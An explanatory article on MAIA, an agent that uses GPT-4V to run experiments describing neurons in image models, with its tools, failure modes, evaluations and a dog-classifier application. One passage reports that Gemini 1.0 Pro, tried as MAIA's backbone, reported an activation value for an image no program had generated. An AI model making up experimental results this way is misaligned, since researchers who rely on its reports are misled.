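# MAIA and automated interpretability agents that run experiments on neural networks

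## What MAIA is and how it runs an experiment

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, is an AI system that runs experiments on other AI systems. A user asks it a question about an image model, usually about what a single small component of the model responds to. MAIA then writes a short program to test the component, runs it and reads the result, repeating these steps until it can answer in plain English. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built MAIA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and introduced it in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year.

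MAIA is a system for interpretability, the part of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Researchers can use these explanations to find out, for example, whether a classifier relies on a person's race or on the background of a photograph. Producing them by hand is slow because a researcher has to explore the data, form a hypothesis, build test images and check the hypothesis against them, and a large network has many thousands of components. MAIA uses a language model to carry out these steps.

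### Neurons, exemplars and one-shot labels

An image model consists of layers, and each layer consists of numbered components called neurons, or units. For each input image, a neuron returns a number called its activation. Many neurons compute a number for each position in the image, which gives a map of where the neuron responds strongly. For these neurons, the activation for the whole image is the highest value on the map.

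Training determines what a neuron responds to, which may be a colour, a texture, a kind of object, or several things that have nothing obvious in common. Researchers usually find out by running a large collection of photographs through the network and keeping the ones that activate the neuron most. These images are called the neuron's exemplars, and for a long time a person had to look at them and describe what they share.

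Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, automated that last step with a method they named MILAN. For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 top exemplars and masks them, so that only the regions with very high activation (above the neuron's 99th percentile) stay visible. It then looks for the description *d* that scores highest on

log p(*d* | *E*) − λ log p(*d*),

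where *E* is the set of masked exemplars. The first term measures how likely a person would be to describe those particular regions as *d*. The second measures how likely a person would be to use *d* for any neuron at all, so subtracting it penalises phrases vague enough to fit everything. Subtracting it in full also penalises ordinary words like "the" and produces clumsy text, which is why the method sets λ to 0.2. It applies the score to 50 candidate phrases and keeps the best.

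Both probabilities come from models that Hernandez and colleagues trained on human descriptions. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, showed each neuron's exemplars to three people, and asked what the highlighted regions had in common, which produced 60,000 descriptions. *CoSy* (2024), a later evaluation of neuron descriptions, identifies MILAN's reliance on this one curated dataset as the main limit on applying the method to other tasks.

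MILAN labels neurons in one shot, describing a fixed set of images without running any follow-up experiment. Some of its errors are captioning errors that a better captioner would fix. Hernandez and colleagues show it calling brass instruments noodle dishes, and missing the cupcakes in a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes. A harder problem arises with their opening example, a neuron in a scene classifier that responds to grass near animals but not to grass on its own. Fifteen pictures of grass with animals nearby fit both that description and plain "grass", because none of them shows grass on its own.

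*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), MIT CSAIL's project page for MAIA, explains that the team came to regard one-shot labels as hypotheses about a limited set of inputs, often imprecise and without causal support. The team, which included several people who had worked on MILAN, wanted a system that would also test these hypotheses as a human experimenter would, but at a scale no human could manage.

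### The parts of MAIA

MAIA reasons with a backbone model, GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that accepts text and images. An earlier agent from the same group could work only with text. At the start of a run, GPT-4V receives an API specification, which lists Python functions with an explanation and usage examples for each, and a user prompt that sets the task. The specification stays much the same from task to task, so a user who wants to switch from studying what neuron 487 does to finding the contexts in which a classifier fails to recognise labradors mainly has to write a different user prompt.

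The specification defines two classes. The System class wraps the model under study. A program specifies the model, layer and neuron number, and can then pass any list of images to the function `system.neuron`. For each image, the function returns the activation and a masked copy that keeps the region responsible for the high activation bright and darkens the rest. Rott Shaham and colleagues used the System class with three networks: ResNet-152, which sorts photographs into categories; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which matches pictures to text.

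The Tools class holds the experimental equipment.

| Function | What the program supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | the neuron | the 15 images with the highest activations from the validation set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with masks and activation values |
| `text2image` | a list of text prompts | one synthetic image per prompt, from the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
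| `edit_images` | text prompts and a matching list of edits | pairs of images, before and after an edit by the model InstructPix2Pix |
| `describe_images` | images and their titles | a description of the highlighted region in each image |
| `summarize_images` | a set of images | a statement of what the highlighted regions share |
| `log_experiment` | activations, images, titles, notes | an entry in a record that later steps can consult |

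In the specification that GPT-4V receives, `edit_images` starts from a text prompt, so a typical edit compares two synthetic pictures rather than changing a real photograph. The two functions that describe images in words call a fresh copy of GPT-4V that has no knowledge of the experiments so far. Rott Shaham and colleagues added these functions to guard against confirmation bias, because a model that has just proposed "neckties" may be more inclined to see neckties in the images than a copy without that history. They observed that MAIA used the functions when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images were complicated. The log serves as MAIA's memory. MAIA chooses what its programs log, and any results they don't log are unavailable to later experiments.

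### The loop, with one neuron as an example

Each run on a single neuron follows the same stages. MAIA looks at some first results and is prompted to summarise what the activating images have in common without relying on earlier guesses. It then writes a numbered list of hypotheses, which should include general and very specific ones and allow for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. It writes one Python function to test them, and software outside the model runs the function and returns the activations and masked images. MAIA revises the list, writes the next function, and continues until it has, in the words of the prompt, proved or disproved all its hypotheses. Then it gives a longer description and a short label. The description should be selective ("dogs running on the grass" and not just "dog") and complete, with OR between the concepts if there are several.

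*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from the researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, describes these stages for one neuron. MAIA began, as it often does, with `dataset_exemplars`, which returned images of people in formal dress and close-ups of their chins and necks. From these images, MAIA hypothesized that the neuron responds to facial expressions, to chins, or to neckties.

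The exemplars cannot decide between the three, since a photograph of someone in formal dress usually contains all of them at once. MAIA therefore generated and edited images to test each hypothesis separately. In one experiment it added a bow tie to an image of a human face. A program for such a test, in the format that MAIA uses, could look like this:

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
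    prompts = ["a close-up portrait of a man in a plain shirt"]
    edits = ["replace the collar with a bow tie"]
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
    activations, masks = system.neuron(images)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, masks, titles, "bow tie test")
```

The program returns the neuron's activation for the portrait before and after the edit. If the neuron responded to chins or facial expressions, the bow tie should make little difference, because the face is the same in both pictures. The bow tie raised the activation, which supports the hypothesis that the neuron responds to neckwear.

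That result leaves open whether the neuron responds only when a person wears the tie. To test this, MAIA next generated bow ties in different settings, including one on a pet and one on a child, as Rott Shaham and colleagues illustrate in their paper. A one-shot labeller cannot run this kind of follow-up test. A high activation for the pet would show that a human chin isn't necessary. A low one would lead MAIA back to a narrower hypothesis, perhaps "bow ties on people".

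The user prompt sets no fixed number of rounds. Rott Shaham and colleagues recruited eight human researchers to describe neurons using the same functions and instructions as MAIA. The recruits took a median of 7 interactions per neuron and as many as 39 for the harder ones, which gives a rough idea of how many rounds a neuron requires.

### What an edited image adds

Researchers select exemplars because their activations are high, so the set contains no image in which the suspected feature is present but the activation is low. Exemplars can suggest which features accompany a high activation, but they can't show what happens when one of those features is missing.

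Editing an image supplies the missing comparison. Suppose *f*(*x*) is the neuron's activation on an image *x*, and *x′* is the same image after one change. If the editor changed nothing else, the difference *f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*) is the effect of that change on the neuron, at least in that image. Edits can also produce combinations that a photograph collection is unlikely to contain. In one experiment, MAIA put antelope horns on a horse, which separates the horns from the animal that normally has them.

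MIT CSAIL describes such edits as causal interventions, which is fair as long as one remembers that they intervene on the network's input. MAIA changes the image that goes into the network and records how the neuron reacts, which shows what the neuron responds to. To learn what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output, an experimenter would have to change the activation itself, for instance by setting it to zero and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. None of the functions in MAIA's specification does this, although the System object holds the loaded model, so a program could in principle do it. A correct description from MAIA is therefore compatible with the neuron having hardly any influence on the model's decisions.

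### Where the loop breaks

MAIA's image tools often failed to make the single, isolated change that the reasoning above assumed. Rott Shaham and colleagues list the common failures in the published version of their paper. InstructPix2Pix fails to remove objects, removes the wrong object, or changes too much or too little of the picture. It also has trouble with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase. Stable Diffusion adds or leaves out parts of the scene, attaches attributes to the wrong object, and handles negative instructions poorly, so a request for a flagpole without a flag may well produce a flag.

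Such errors can lead MAIA to the wrong conclusion. If MAIA asks the editor to remove a bow tie and the editor leaves it in place, the activation stays high and the tie seems irrelevant. The API specification therefore prohibits wording like "remove" in favor of "replace ... with ..." or "change the color of ... to ...", so MAIA requests a plain shirt in place of the bow tie. The rule reduced these failures but did not eliminate them, and Rott Shaham and colleagues report that bad images sometimes led MAIA to a wrong description. The descriptions improved when they switched to a better image generator.

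MAIA can show confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a hypothesis and stop there, and better images would not fix this. In a clear case from the paper's appendix, MAIA generated an underwater scene with a diver that activated the neuron more than any of its dataset exemplars did. It ran no further tests and gave a final description that fitted that one image but was far too specific for the neuron. Testing a few more images, such as water without a diver or the same colours on dry land, could have shown which part of the scene mattered.

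Rott Shaham and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the agent, but their instructions may have contributed to it. After each experiment, the user prompt tells MAIA to revise its list of hypotheses, then adds, "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." With an unreliable image generator, a low activation may mean only that the image came out wrong, so it makes sense not to drop a hypothesis after every bad image. But a hypothesis fails mainly when it predicts a high activation and the image produces a low one, and MAIA would disregard that result if it followed the rule literally. It would also rarely revise its hypotheses after one image happened to produce a record activation, because few later images would exceed that value.

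The log seems to have the same effect. It can include an instruction to keep experimenting if activations are below a threshold set by `dataset_exemplars`. An image that produces higher activations than the exemplars presumably clears this threshold, so the instruction no longer applies.

The prompt also contains opposing instructions to test every hypothesis and to finish only after several experiments have confirmed the answer. GPT-4V did not follow these in the underwater case, so the wording can be at most part of the cause. Running MAIA on the same neurons with the sentence deleted would show how much it contributes, but the paper's ablations vary the tools, not the prompt.

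A related fault is that MAIA draws conclusions from small samples. The function `text2image` makes one picture per prompt, and most of the usage examples in the specification test one to three prompts. Two synthetic portraits, one with a bow tie and one without, provide only one comparison, and a diffusion model would generate different portraits the next time. MAIA could generate thirty such pairs and average the results, but the specification gives no example of doing so. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA still needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and hasty conclusions, and they warn that its failure to find a problem in a model is no evidence that the model has none.

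### Newer backbones

MAIA uses Stable Diffusion v1.5 and InstructPix2Pix, two image models from 2022, and GPT-4V, which appeared a year later. By the end of 2026, all three are several generations old. Some of the faults above, particularly the image tools' failures to follow instructions, therefore come from these components rather than from the idea of an agent that runs experiments.

In 2024, few models were suitable as MAIA's backbone. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried two alternatives to GPT-4V, the open model LLaVA-Next and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both understood the task and wrote experiments, but they tended to caption the returned images instead of revising their hypotheses, and they copied the usage examples from the specification. LLaVA-Next often wrote code that would not run. Gemini made up data. After an experiment with a dog standing on grass, it reported an activation of 14.21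 for a cat lying on grass, although no program had generated that image.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a comparison of methods for describing neurons, reran MAIA with GPT-4o, a newer, cheaper and better OpenAI model. Even with GPT-4o, MAIA produced no description for about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in another on the first run, and these needed a second run. Other vision-language models still failed to write working code, or lost track of the images when the prompt was long.

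Rott Shaham and colleagues released public code for neuron labelling in July 2024 and added synthetic test neurons in August, the latest update listed in the code's instructions. Users need an OpenAI access key, and the instructions list no newer backbone or image generator. Researchers who want a newer model may have to add it themselves, which the modular design makes possible.

In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build classifiers that decide using a small set of concepts, and use MAIA-style agents to name those concepts after selecting them. More tools and more rounds of testing make the names more reliable, but the researchers consider this too expensive to run over a full dictionary of thousands of concepts. They therefore use the method only for the few dozen concepts a classifier needs, and they still want a person to check each name.

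## How accurate MAIA's descriptions of neurons are

Nobody knows the correct description of a neuron in a trained network, so Rott Shaham and colleagues judge MAIA's descriptions by how well they predict the neuron's behaviour. If a neuron is correctly described as responding to intricate masks, new pictures of masks should activate it strongly and pictures of unrelated things should not. They also built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, and asked people to predict a neuron's behaviour from its description.

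### The predictive test

The test compares descriptions of the same neuron by MAIA, by MILAN and by a human researcher. It has four steps.

1. A fresh copy of GPT-4 reads each description and writes 7 prompts for positive images, which should activate the neuron strongly, and 7 for neutral images. For "intricate masks", the positive prompts include a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, and the neutral ones a red bus.
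2. All the prompts go into one pool, which makes 3 × 14 = 42 per neuron.
3. Another copy of GPT-4 takes one description at a time and picks the 7 prompts in the pool that fit it best and the 7 that fit it least.
4. An image generator (DALL-E 3, in the published version) turns the chosen prompts into pictures, and the program records the neuron's activation on each.

Each description *d* then has a set of positive images *P* and a set of neutral images *N*. A good description should produce a large gap between them:

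gap(*d*) = mean activation on *P* − mean activation on *N*.

Pooling the prompts exposes incomplete descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and to dogs, and MILAN describes it as "trains" while MAIA describes it as "trains OR dogs". If "trains" were tested only on its own prompts, it would get seven pictures of trains and seven of things like flowers, and it would look perfect. But the pool also contains dog prompts from MAIA's description. Dogs fit "trains" badly, so GPT-4 may pick them as neutral images for MILAN's description. The neuron would activate on them, which would shrink MILAN's gap.

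This works only if at least one description names the missing concept. If all three miss the dogs, the pool probably contains no dogs. The test is also lenient towards descriptions that are slightly too narrow. If the label is "steam trains" and the neuron responds to all trains, pictures of other trains fit the label moderately well. They will probably be among the 28 prompts that GPT-4 leaves out, so the label isn't penalized.

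The test ranks methods, but it does not measure how accurate any of them is. Activations have different scales in different neurons and layers, and nobody knows how large a gap the perfect description would produce, so a gap of 5 cannot be converted into a score such as "80% correct". Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly distinguishes between labelling methods, and that it is informative only if those methods produce relevant prompts. When they normalised activations by percentile, so that neurons with large values would not dominate the average, MAIA still beat MILAN.

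### Results by layer

Rott Shaham and colleagues drew 100 neurons at random from each of ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP, taking more from the later layers, whose features are easier to interpret. The eight researchers labelled a quarter of the neurons in each layer, one person per neuron. The table shows the gaps calculated from the activations in the April 2024 preprint.

| Network and layer | Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Human |
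|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, conv. 1 | 10 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| ResNet-152, res. 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| ResNet-152, res. 2 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| ResNet-152, res. 3 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-152, res. 4 | 30 | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| **ResNet-152, published average** | 100 | 1.57 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| DINO, MLP 1 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| DINO, MLP 3 | 5 | −0.33 | −0.06 | −0.34 |
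| DINO, MLP 5 | 20 | −0.16 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| DINO, MLP 7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| DINO, MLP 9 | 25 | 4.65 | 7.12 | 9.70 |
| DINO, MLP 11 | 25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1.88 |
| **DINO, published average** | 100 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| CLIP, res. 1 | 10 | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| CLIP, res. 2 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| CLIP, res. 3 | 30 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| CLIP, res. 4 | 40 | 2.26 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
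| **CLIP, published average** | 100 | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

For the 30 neurons tested in res. 4, the last layer group of ResNet-152, MAIA's positive images produced an average activation of 7.10 and its neutral images 1.74, a gap of 5.36. MILAN's gap was 3.37 and the researchers' was 5.90, so MAIA's was about four fifths of the way from MILAN's to the researchers'. These neurons account for nearly all of MAIA's lead over MILAN in ResNet-152, since the two methods are about equal in the other layers.

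In res. 1 and res. 2 the gaps are close to zero, so the descriptions predicted almost nothing. The researchers' gaps are even slightly negative, because their neutral images activated the neurons more than their positive ones. MAIA's reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. Early neurons often respond to small patterns such as edges and textures, which occur somewhere in nearly every photograph. Since the activation for an image is the highest value anywhere in it, a picture of a red bus may activate the neuron as strongly as the intended picture. The first layer is an exception, with gaps of about 4 regardless of who or what wrote the descriptions.

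The DINO averages contain an error. The preprint gives MAIA's neutral average as 0.54, but weighting its rows by the number of neurons gives about −0.22. That raises MAIA's gap from 1.39 to 2.15, almost equal to the published human gap of 2.20. But the human averages don't match their rows either, and the same weighting gives a human gap of about 3.3, although the exact number of neurons that people labelled in each layer could shift this somewhat. The researchers are well ahead of MAIA in the rows for MLP 7, 9 and 11.

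MILAN was also a fairly weak baseline. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, had introduced another one-shot method, which uses a model trained on images and text to match neurons with concepts. It needs no labelled data and can label every neuron in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. Rott Shaham and colleagues added CLIP-Dissect to the layer-by-layer results in the published version of their paper, where its average gap is slightly larger than MAIA's on both ResNet-152 and CLIP. MAIA's lead over MILAN is therefore weak evidence that ordinary neuron labels require experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues reply that such comparisons evaluate only part of what MAIA can do, since a one-shot labeller cannot do tasks that require further experiments.

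### Neurons with a known answer

Rott Shaham and colleagues built synthetic neurons from two existing vision models so that they would have known correct descriptions to compare with MAIA's. Grounded DINO, an object detector unrelated to the DINO network above, draws a box around whatever a text prompt names. SAM, a segmentation model, then finds the object's exact outline. The synthetic neuron returns the detector's confidence as its activation, along with a masked image showing the object, so MAIA can study it with the same functions it uses on real neurons.

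The synthetic neurons used to test MAIA are of three types. Some detect a single concept, such as stripes. Others detect either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and return the average of the two activations when both are present. Conditional neurons detect one concept only when another is also in the picture, such as a dog only if there is a leash. The paper gives the total as 85, but the neurons it lists (45 single, 24 either-or and 19 conditional) add up to 88.

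For each comparison, ten judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the true label and two descriptions and chose the one that better matched the label. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of trials, MAIA's to the human researchers' in 53%, and the researchers' to MILAN's in 83%. The concepts came from the human annotations used to train MILAN, which should, if anything, have favoured MILAN.

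The published 95% confidence intervals are ±0.1 percentage points or less, which seems far too narrow. The researchers labelled a quarter of the synthetic neurons, about 21. With ten judges per neuron, that gives roughly 210 judgments, and a standard calculation puts the interval at about 53% ± 7 points. The result is compatible with a tie or a small lead for either MAIA or the researchers. MAIA's lead over MILAN is much too large to be due to sampling error. Judges had to choose a description even when both were poor, so their preferences don't show that the chosen descriptions were right.

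Synthetic neurons are easier to describe than many real ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues checked that the detector could find every concept on their list, which limited the list to simple things with names. They note that this design cannot imitate neurons that detect edges, or neurons that respond to a visual pattern shared by different objects, such as the spokes of a bicycle wheel and the petals of a flower. Early layers of real networks contain many such neurons, and the descriptions were least predictive in those layers.

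### Are the descriptions comparable to those of experts?

In the abstract of the published paper, Rott Shaham and colleagues call MAIA's descriptions "comparable to those generated by expert human experimenters". The forced-choice study supports this claim for synthetic neurons, and the predictive test supports it for CLIP. Their most direct evidence on real neurons, which appears only in an appendix, is less favourable.

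In that study, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave people a description of a neuron and four sets of four ImageNet photographs. One set strongly activated the neuron, and the other three were random. Participants had to find the right set, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Ten people did each task, for 25 neurons per network.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
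| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

This study has advantages over the predictive test because it uses real photographs, has a scale with a fixed minimum and maximum, and measures whether a description is useful to a person. MAIA's descriptions scored higher than MILAN's but lower than human descriptions on all three networks. The confidence intervals extend about 4 to 6 points on either side, so the difference on CLIP could be chance and the one on ResNet-152 is borderline, but the 14-point difference on DINO is too large to be chance. The intervals also seem to be calculated as if all 250 answers were independent, although the answers concern only 25 neurons, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

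The expert researchers used MAIA's own tools and prompt, so the comparison fairly tests reasoning with the same equipment. It doesn't show how well a specialist could describe a neuron with a free choice of methods. Overall, MAIA comes close to these researchers on simple concepts and on CLIP, but falls clearly short of them on DINO.

### What the tools contribute

Rott Shaham and colleagues also removed or replaced some of MAIA's tools and repeated the predictive test on the neurons that people had labelled. One version had real exemplars but could not generate images, another could generate images but had no exemplars, and a third used DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion. The preprint labels its results columns only by image source, and they appear to correspond to these versions as follows.

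| Network | Exemplars only | Generated images only | With DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

The exemplars-only version of MAIA is closest to one-shot labelling, because it can reason about the images but cannot make new ones to test a hypothesis. Its gap from the complete system is the smallest on every network, and nearly disappears on CLIP. Comparing these two versions gives better evidence that experiments help than comparing MAIA with MILAN, since the backbone stays the same. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that neither reduced version matched the complete system, which worked best when it began with exemplars and then tested synthetic images.

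DALL-E 3 increased the gap by about 0.9 on ResNet-152 and about 0.6 on CLIP, but did not improve it on DINO (2.15 against 2.21). Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA is limited by its tools rather than by its ability to use them, but this conclusion is too general given the DINO result. In the published protocol, DALL-E 3 also makes the test images. An agent that experiments with DALL-E 3 may therefore learn how the neuron reacts to that generator's images, which would help it on the test without making its description more accurate for photographs.

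### Checking the test itself

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined the metrics that researchers use to score neuron descriptions. They class MAIA's test as closely related to the mean activation difference, which is the neuron's average activation on inputs that contain the described concept minus its average on inputs that do not. They ran two simple checks on 18 metrics. The Missing Labels Test takes a correct description and randomly removes half of its positive labels, as if the description covered only half of the right images. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if the description were too general. In both tests, a sound metric should score the altered description lower.

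The mean activation difference detected extra labels for over 99% of neurons, but missing labels for only about 60%. Oikarinen and colleagues required more than 90% on each test. They attribute most failures to rare concepts. For example, suppose a neuron returns 1 for trains and 0 for everything else, and one image in a thousand contains a train. The correct description scores 1 − 0 = 1. A description that covers only half the trains still has an average activation of 1 on its positive images. The missed trains count as negative images, but they raise the average there to only 0.0005, so the score barely drops, from 1 to 0.9995.

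MAIA's pooled test partly protects against this. It uses only seven neutral images, so a single missed train among them would raise their average to about 0.14. But this can happen only if another description brings the train into the pool and GPT-4 then selects it as neutral. Oikarinen and colleagues see a general problem with generated images, because a prompt names only some of what a neuron might respond to. They recommend against relying on such tests alone and favour metrics that passed both checks, such as the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept over a whole dataset.

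Correlation is expensive to measure with people because they would have to label every image for every description. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) cut the estimated cost of a large comparison from $108,000 to $720. They showed people mainly the images most informative about the correlation, and combined the answers in a way that allowed for a 13% error rate. In this comparison, which covered two vision models, the best descriptions came from Linear Explanations, a method from the same research group that describes a neuron as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It outperformed the methods based on language models, including MAIA.

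This result partly reflects a difference in aims. MAIA is prompted to find the concepts that *maximally* activate a neuron, but a correlation over all images also depends on moderate activations. A weighted sum can represent those by giving concepts different weights, while a label like "dogs OR cats" treats both concepts alike. Even so, the comparison suggests that MAIA's labels don't describe a neuron's whole behaviour well.

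*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, a method that uses generated images to discard bad descriptions as well as score them. SIEVE selects neurons whose high activations stand out from their typical ones, groups the top images into clusters and proposes concepts for each cluster. It then generates images of each concept and measures the activation rate, the share of these images on which the neuron exceeds the level that only 1% of real images reach. Of the concepts proposed for one neuron, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26.

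On the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE reached an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 46% for MILAN. Ji and colleagues did not test MAIA. SIEVE discards concepts with below-average activation rates before averaging, which necessarily raises its score. Without this step, its rate was 73%, still well above the other methods. On the final layer, where the correct labels are known, SIEVE was only about as good as CLIP-Dissect. Like MAIA's test, the activation rate doesn't reveal when a description is too narrow, because images of "black cats" would all activate a neuron that responds to every cat.

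### Whether single neurons are worth describing

SIEVE leaves some neurons without a description because Ji and colleagues believe that not every neuron has a clear function. Many interpretability researchers have doubted that single neurons are the right things to describe at all. Their main reason is polysemanticity, the apparent tendency of neurons to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, the mix of concepts in any one neuron is largely arbitrary, and researchers should separate the concepts before describing them. The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into a few active parts.

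In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that this was a misreading. He had helped find the example that introduced superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks it was ordinary generalisation, since no later neuron reads that combination back out. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret before, and 99–100% were afterwards. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

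Cammarata reports similar results for language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons that extend to neighbouring patterns during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". A person who saw only the first and last patterns would probably call them unrelated.

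Cammarata notes that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis. An automated project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so that figure and the essay's do not measure the same thing. The early layers in MAIA's evaluation might also count against the essay's percentages, because even the researchers' descriptions failed to predict activations there. The cause might be the neurons, or it might equally be a test that cannot isolate an edge or a texture.

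The dispute affects how to read a label such as "trains OR dogs". If superposition is the explanation, the label may correctly describe an arbitrary mixture, and more experiments on the neuron would not make it more meaningful. If Cammarata is right, the OR is often a sign that the labeller has missed a connection, which an agent could look for with more experiments. MAIA's procedure is the same either way, because it needs only a number for each image. A feature found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also supplies such a number, and Oikarinen and colleagues treat neurons and SAE features alike in their framework.

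## Finding spurious features and biases in image classifiers

MAIA can also study a classifier's answers when given a different user prompt. A classifier scores each image on every category, and MAIA can treat one of these scores like the activation of a neuron. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried two such prompts. One instructs MAIA to check whether a neuron reliably indicates a single dog breed, and the other to find the settings in which a classifier's score for an object rises or falls.

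### Removing spurious features from a dog classifier

A spurious feature correlates with the correct label in the training data but not in general. Spawrious, a dataset of synthetic dog pictures, deliberately includes such features by showing Labradors, Welsh corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds against backgrounds such as snow, jungle, desert and beach. Each breed appears with a certain background in the training images, but the pairings change in the test images. A network that learned to recognise corgis by the snow around them would therefore fail on the test images.

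Rott Shaham and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on 22,810 of these pictures. Its last layer has 512 neurons, and a final linear step combines their activations into a score for each breed. If some of these neurons respond to dogs and others to backgrounds, a classifier that uses only the dog neurons should be more accurate when the backgrounds change. The researchers built such a classifier in three steps.

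1. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the 512 activations. They added an L1 penalty, which charges the regression for the absolute size of its weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. They adjusted the penalty until 50 neurons had non-zero weights.
2. MAIA ran experiments on each of the 50 neurons and labelled it SELECTIVE or SPURIOUS. It labelled 22 SELECTIVE.
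3. They trained a new logistic regression, without the penalty, on those 22 neurons.

Both regressions used 2,534 validation images with the same misleading pairings as the training data.

Under the prompt's strict standard, a neuron is SELECTIVE only if it activates for a single breed across different backgrounds. If MAIA is unsure, it should lean towards SPURIOUS. This makes sense because discarding a good neuron does little harm if others detect the same breed, while keeping a background neuron gives the regression a misleading feature. MAIA often tested all four breeds in different environments. When a neuron's exemplars all had the same background, it checked whether the background was causing the activations.

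| Neurons in the final classifier | Number | Balanced data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 512 | no | 0.731 |
| Chosen by L1 penalty | 50 | no | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | no | 0.705 |
| Chosen by stronger L1 penalty | 22 | no | 0.757 |
| Chosen from MILAN's labels | 23 | no | 0.786 |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's one-shot labels | 23 | no | 0.690 |
| **Chosen by MAIA** | 22 | no | **0.837** |
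| Chosen by tuned L1 penalty | 147 | yes | 0.830 |
| Chosen by stronger L1 penalty | 22 | yes | 0.865 |

MAIA's selection raised accuracy by 10.6 points over the original model. Nearly half of that gain came from the L1 penalty, which had already raised accuracy to 0.779. Having fewer neurons doesn't explain the rest, since both other ways of cutting the 50 down to 22 lowered accuracy. The random choice is the closest comparison because it uses the same regression and the same number of neurons. Its average accuracy over 100 draws was 0.705 ± 0.05. If the ± is a standard deviation, MAIA's result is about 2.6 standard deviations higher, so a random draw would be unlikely to match it. But the experiment covers only one trained network and one selection by MAIA, and the result could vary with either.

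The one-shot labels test whether MAIA's experiments were necessary. When GPT-4V, MAIA's own backbone, only described exemplars, accuracy was almost 15 points lower than with MAIA. However, the two had different tasks. MAIA had to decide whether a neuron was selective for one breed, while GPT-4V only described the exemplars, and the researchers then kept every neuron whose description concerned dogs rather than backgrounds. A neuron that responds to both corgis and bulldogs would pass that filter. Showing GPT-4V the exemplars and asking for the same SELECTIVE or SPURIOUS verdict would have been fairer. GPT-4V would probably still have struggled, since breed and background go together in the exemplars too.

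The last two rows show what a researcher could achieve with 320 balanced images, in which the backgrounds no longer predict the breed. A tuned regression reached 0.830, and one restricted to 22 neurons reached 0.865. MAIA's selection therefore did about as well as these regressions, although MAIA saw only exemplars from the unbalanced dataset.

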